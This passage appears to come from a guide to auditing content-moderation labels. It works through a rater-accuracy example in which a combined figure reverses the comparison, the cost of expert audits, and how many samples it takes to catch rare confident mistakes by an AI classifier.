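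As the blood cell experiment suggested, items used to measure raters should match the ordinary mix of cases. Adding audited cases to the queue does little by itself to restore that mix. Suppose violations make up half of the 1,500 escalated posts and a tenth of the routine ones. Adding 500 routine posts lowers violations from 50% of the queue to 40%, but they make up only 16% of all posts. Lowering them to 30% would take 1,500 routine posts in total, which would double the raters' work.

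Every report about raters should give results for routine and escalated cases separately, because a combined figure can reverse a comparison. For example, Ana could be more accurate than Ben on both kinds of case but have a lower combined accuracy because she gets many more of the hard ones.

| | Errors on routine cases | Errors on escalated cases | Escalated share of their work | Combined error rate |
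|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 24% | 80% | 20% |
| Ben | 7% | 26% | 20% | 11% |

A manager who saw only the last column would think that Ana makes almost twice as many mistakes as Ben.

### The cost of checking easy cases

The obvious objection to an audit is that it wastes expert time. In the running example, reviewing 480 of the 500 audited cases only confirms that the AI was right. The company could instead have adjusted its escalation threshold to send people the 500 routine cases on which the AI was least confident. If the AI would get 15% of those wrong and people would get 10% wrong, this would result in 25 fewer errors.

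An audit of 500 routine cases may add errors if the company lets the rater's answer replace the AI's, because people get 30 of those cases wrong and the AI gets only 20 wrong. The rater's answer should replace the AI's only after adjudication, which would correct about 19 errors. The audit increases the number of labels by a third, and it fixes slightly fewer mistakes than the same 500 labels could have fixed elsewhere.

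Without an audit, the company can't tell whether the AI is wrong on 4% of routine cases or 10%, a difference of 510 errors in every 10,000 cases. The 25 errors it could otherwise have prevented are few by comparison, provided it would act on a bad result. It's also easy to reduce the expert time needed. Ordinary raters can do the first pass and leave experts only the 48 or so disagreements. If neither the AI nor the users' requests have changed much, one audit can cover several batches.

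The objection is stronger when the errors are very rare. Suppose an AI settles a million routine cases and makes the same confident mistake on 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000. An audit of 500 cases has a 5% chance of including at least one of these mistakes, and an audit of 3,000 has a 26% chance. To have a 95% chance, people would need to check about 30,000 cases. Checking that many might be worthwhile if the AI is missing threats of violence, but not if it is mislabelling jokes.

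A company can improve its chances by looking where such mistakes are likely. Suppose user complaints or an automatic check single out 10,000 of the million cases, and these include 80 of the 100 mistakes. If people label 2,000 of those cases and 1,000 of the other 990,000, they will find about 16 mistakes in the first group, enough to recognise the pattern and fix it. But the check has to fail in different ways from the AI. A second language model might not help much, because stronger models often repeated JEV's confident mistakes.

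The 20 mistakes outside the suspicious group are still hard to detect. The sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including one, and if it does, that one will count as 990 mistakes. If it includes none, the company can say only that the other 990,000 cases probably contain fewer than about 3,000 mistakes. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about 30,000 more labels, all from cases that neither the AI nor the check gave reason to doubt.
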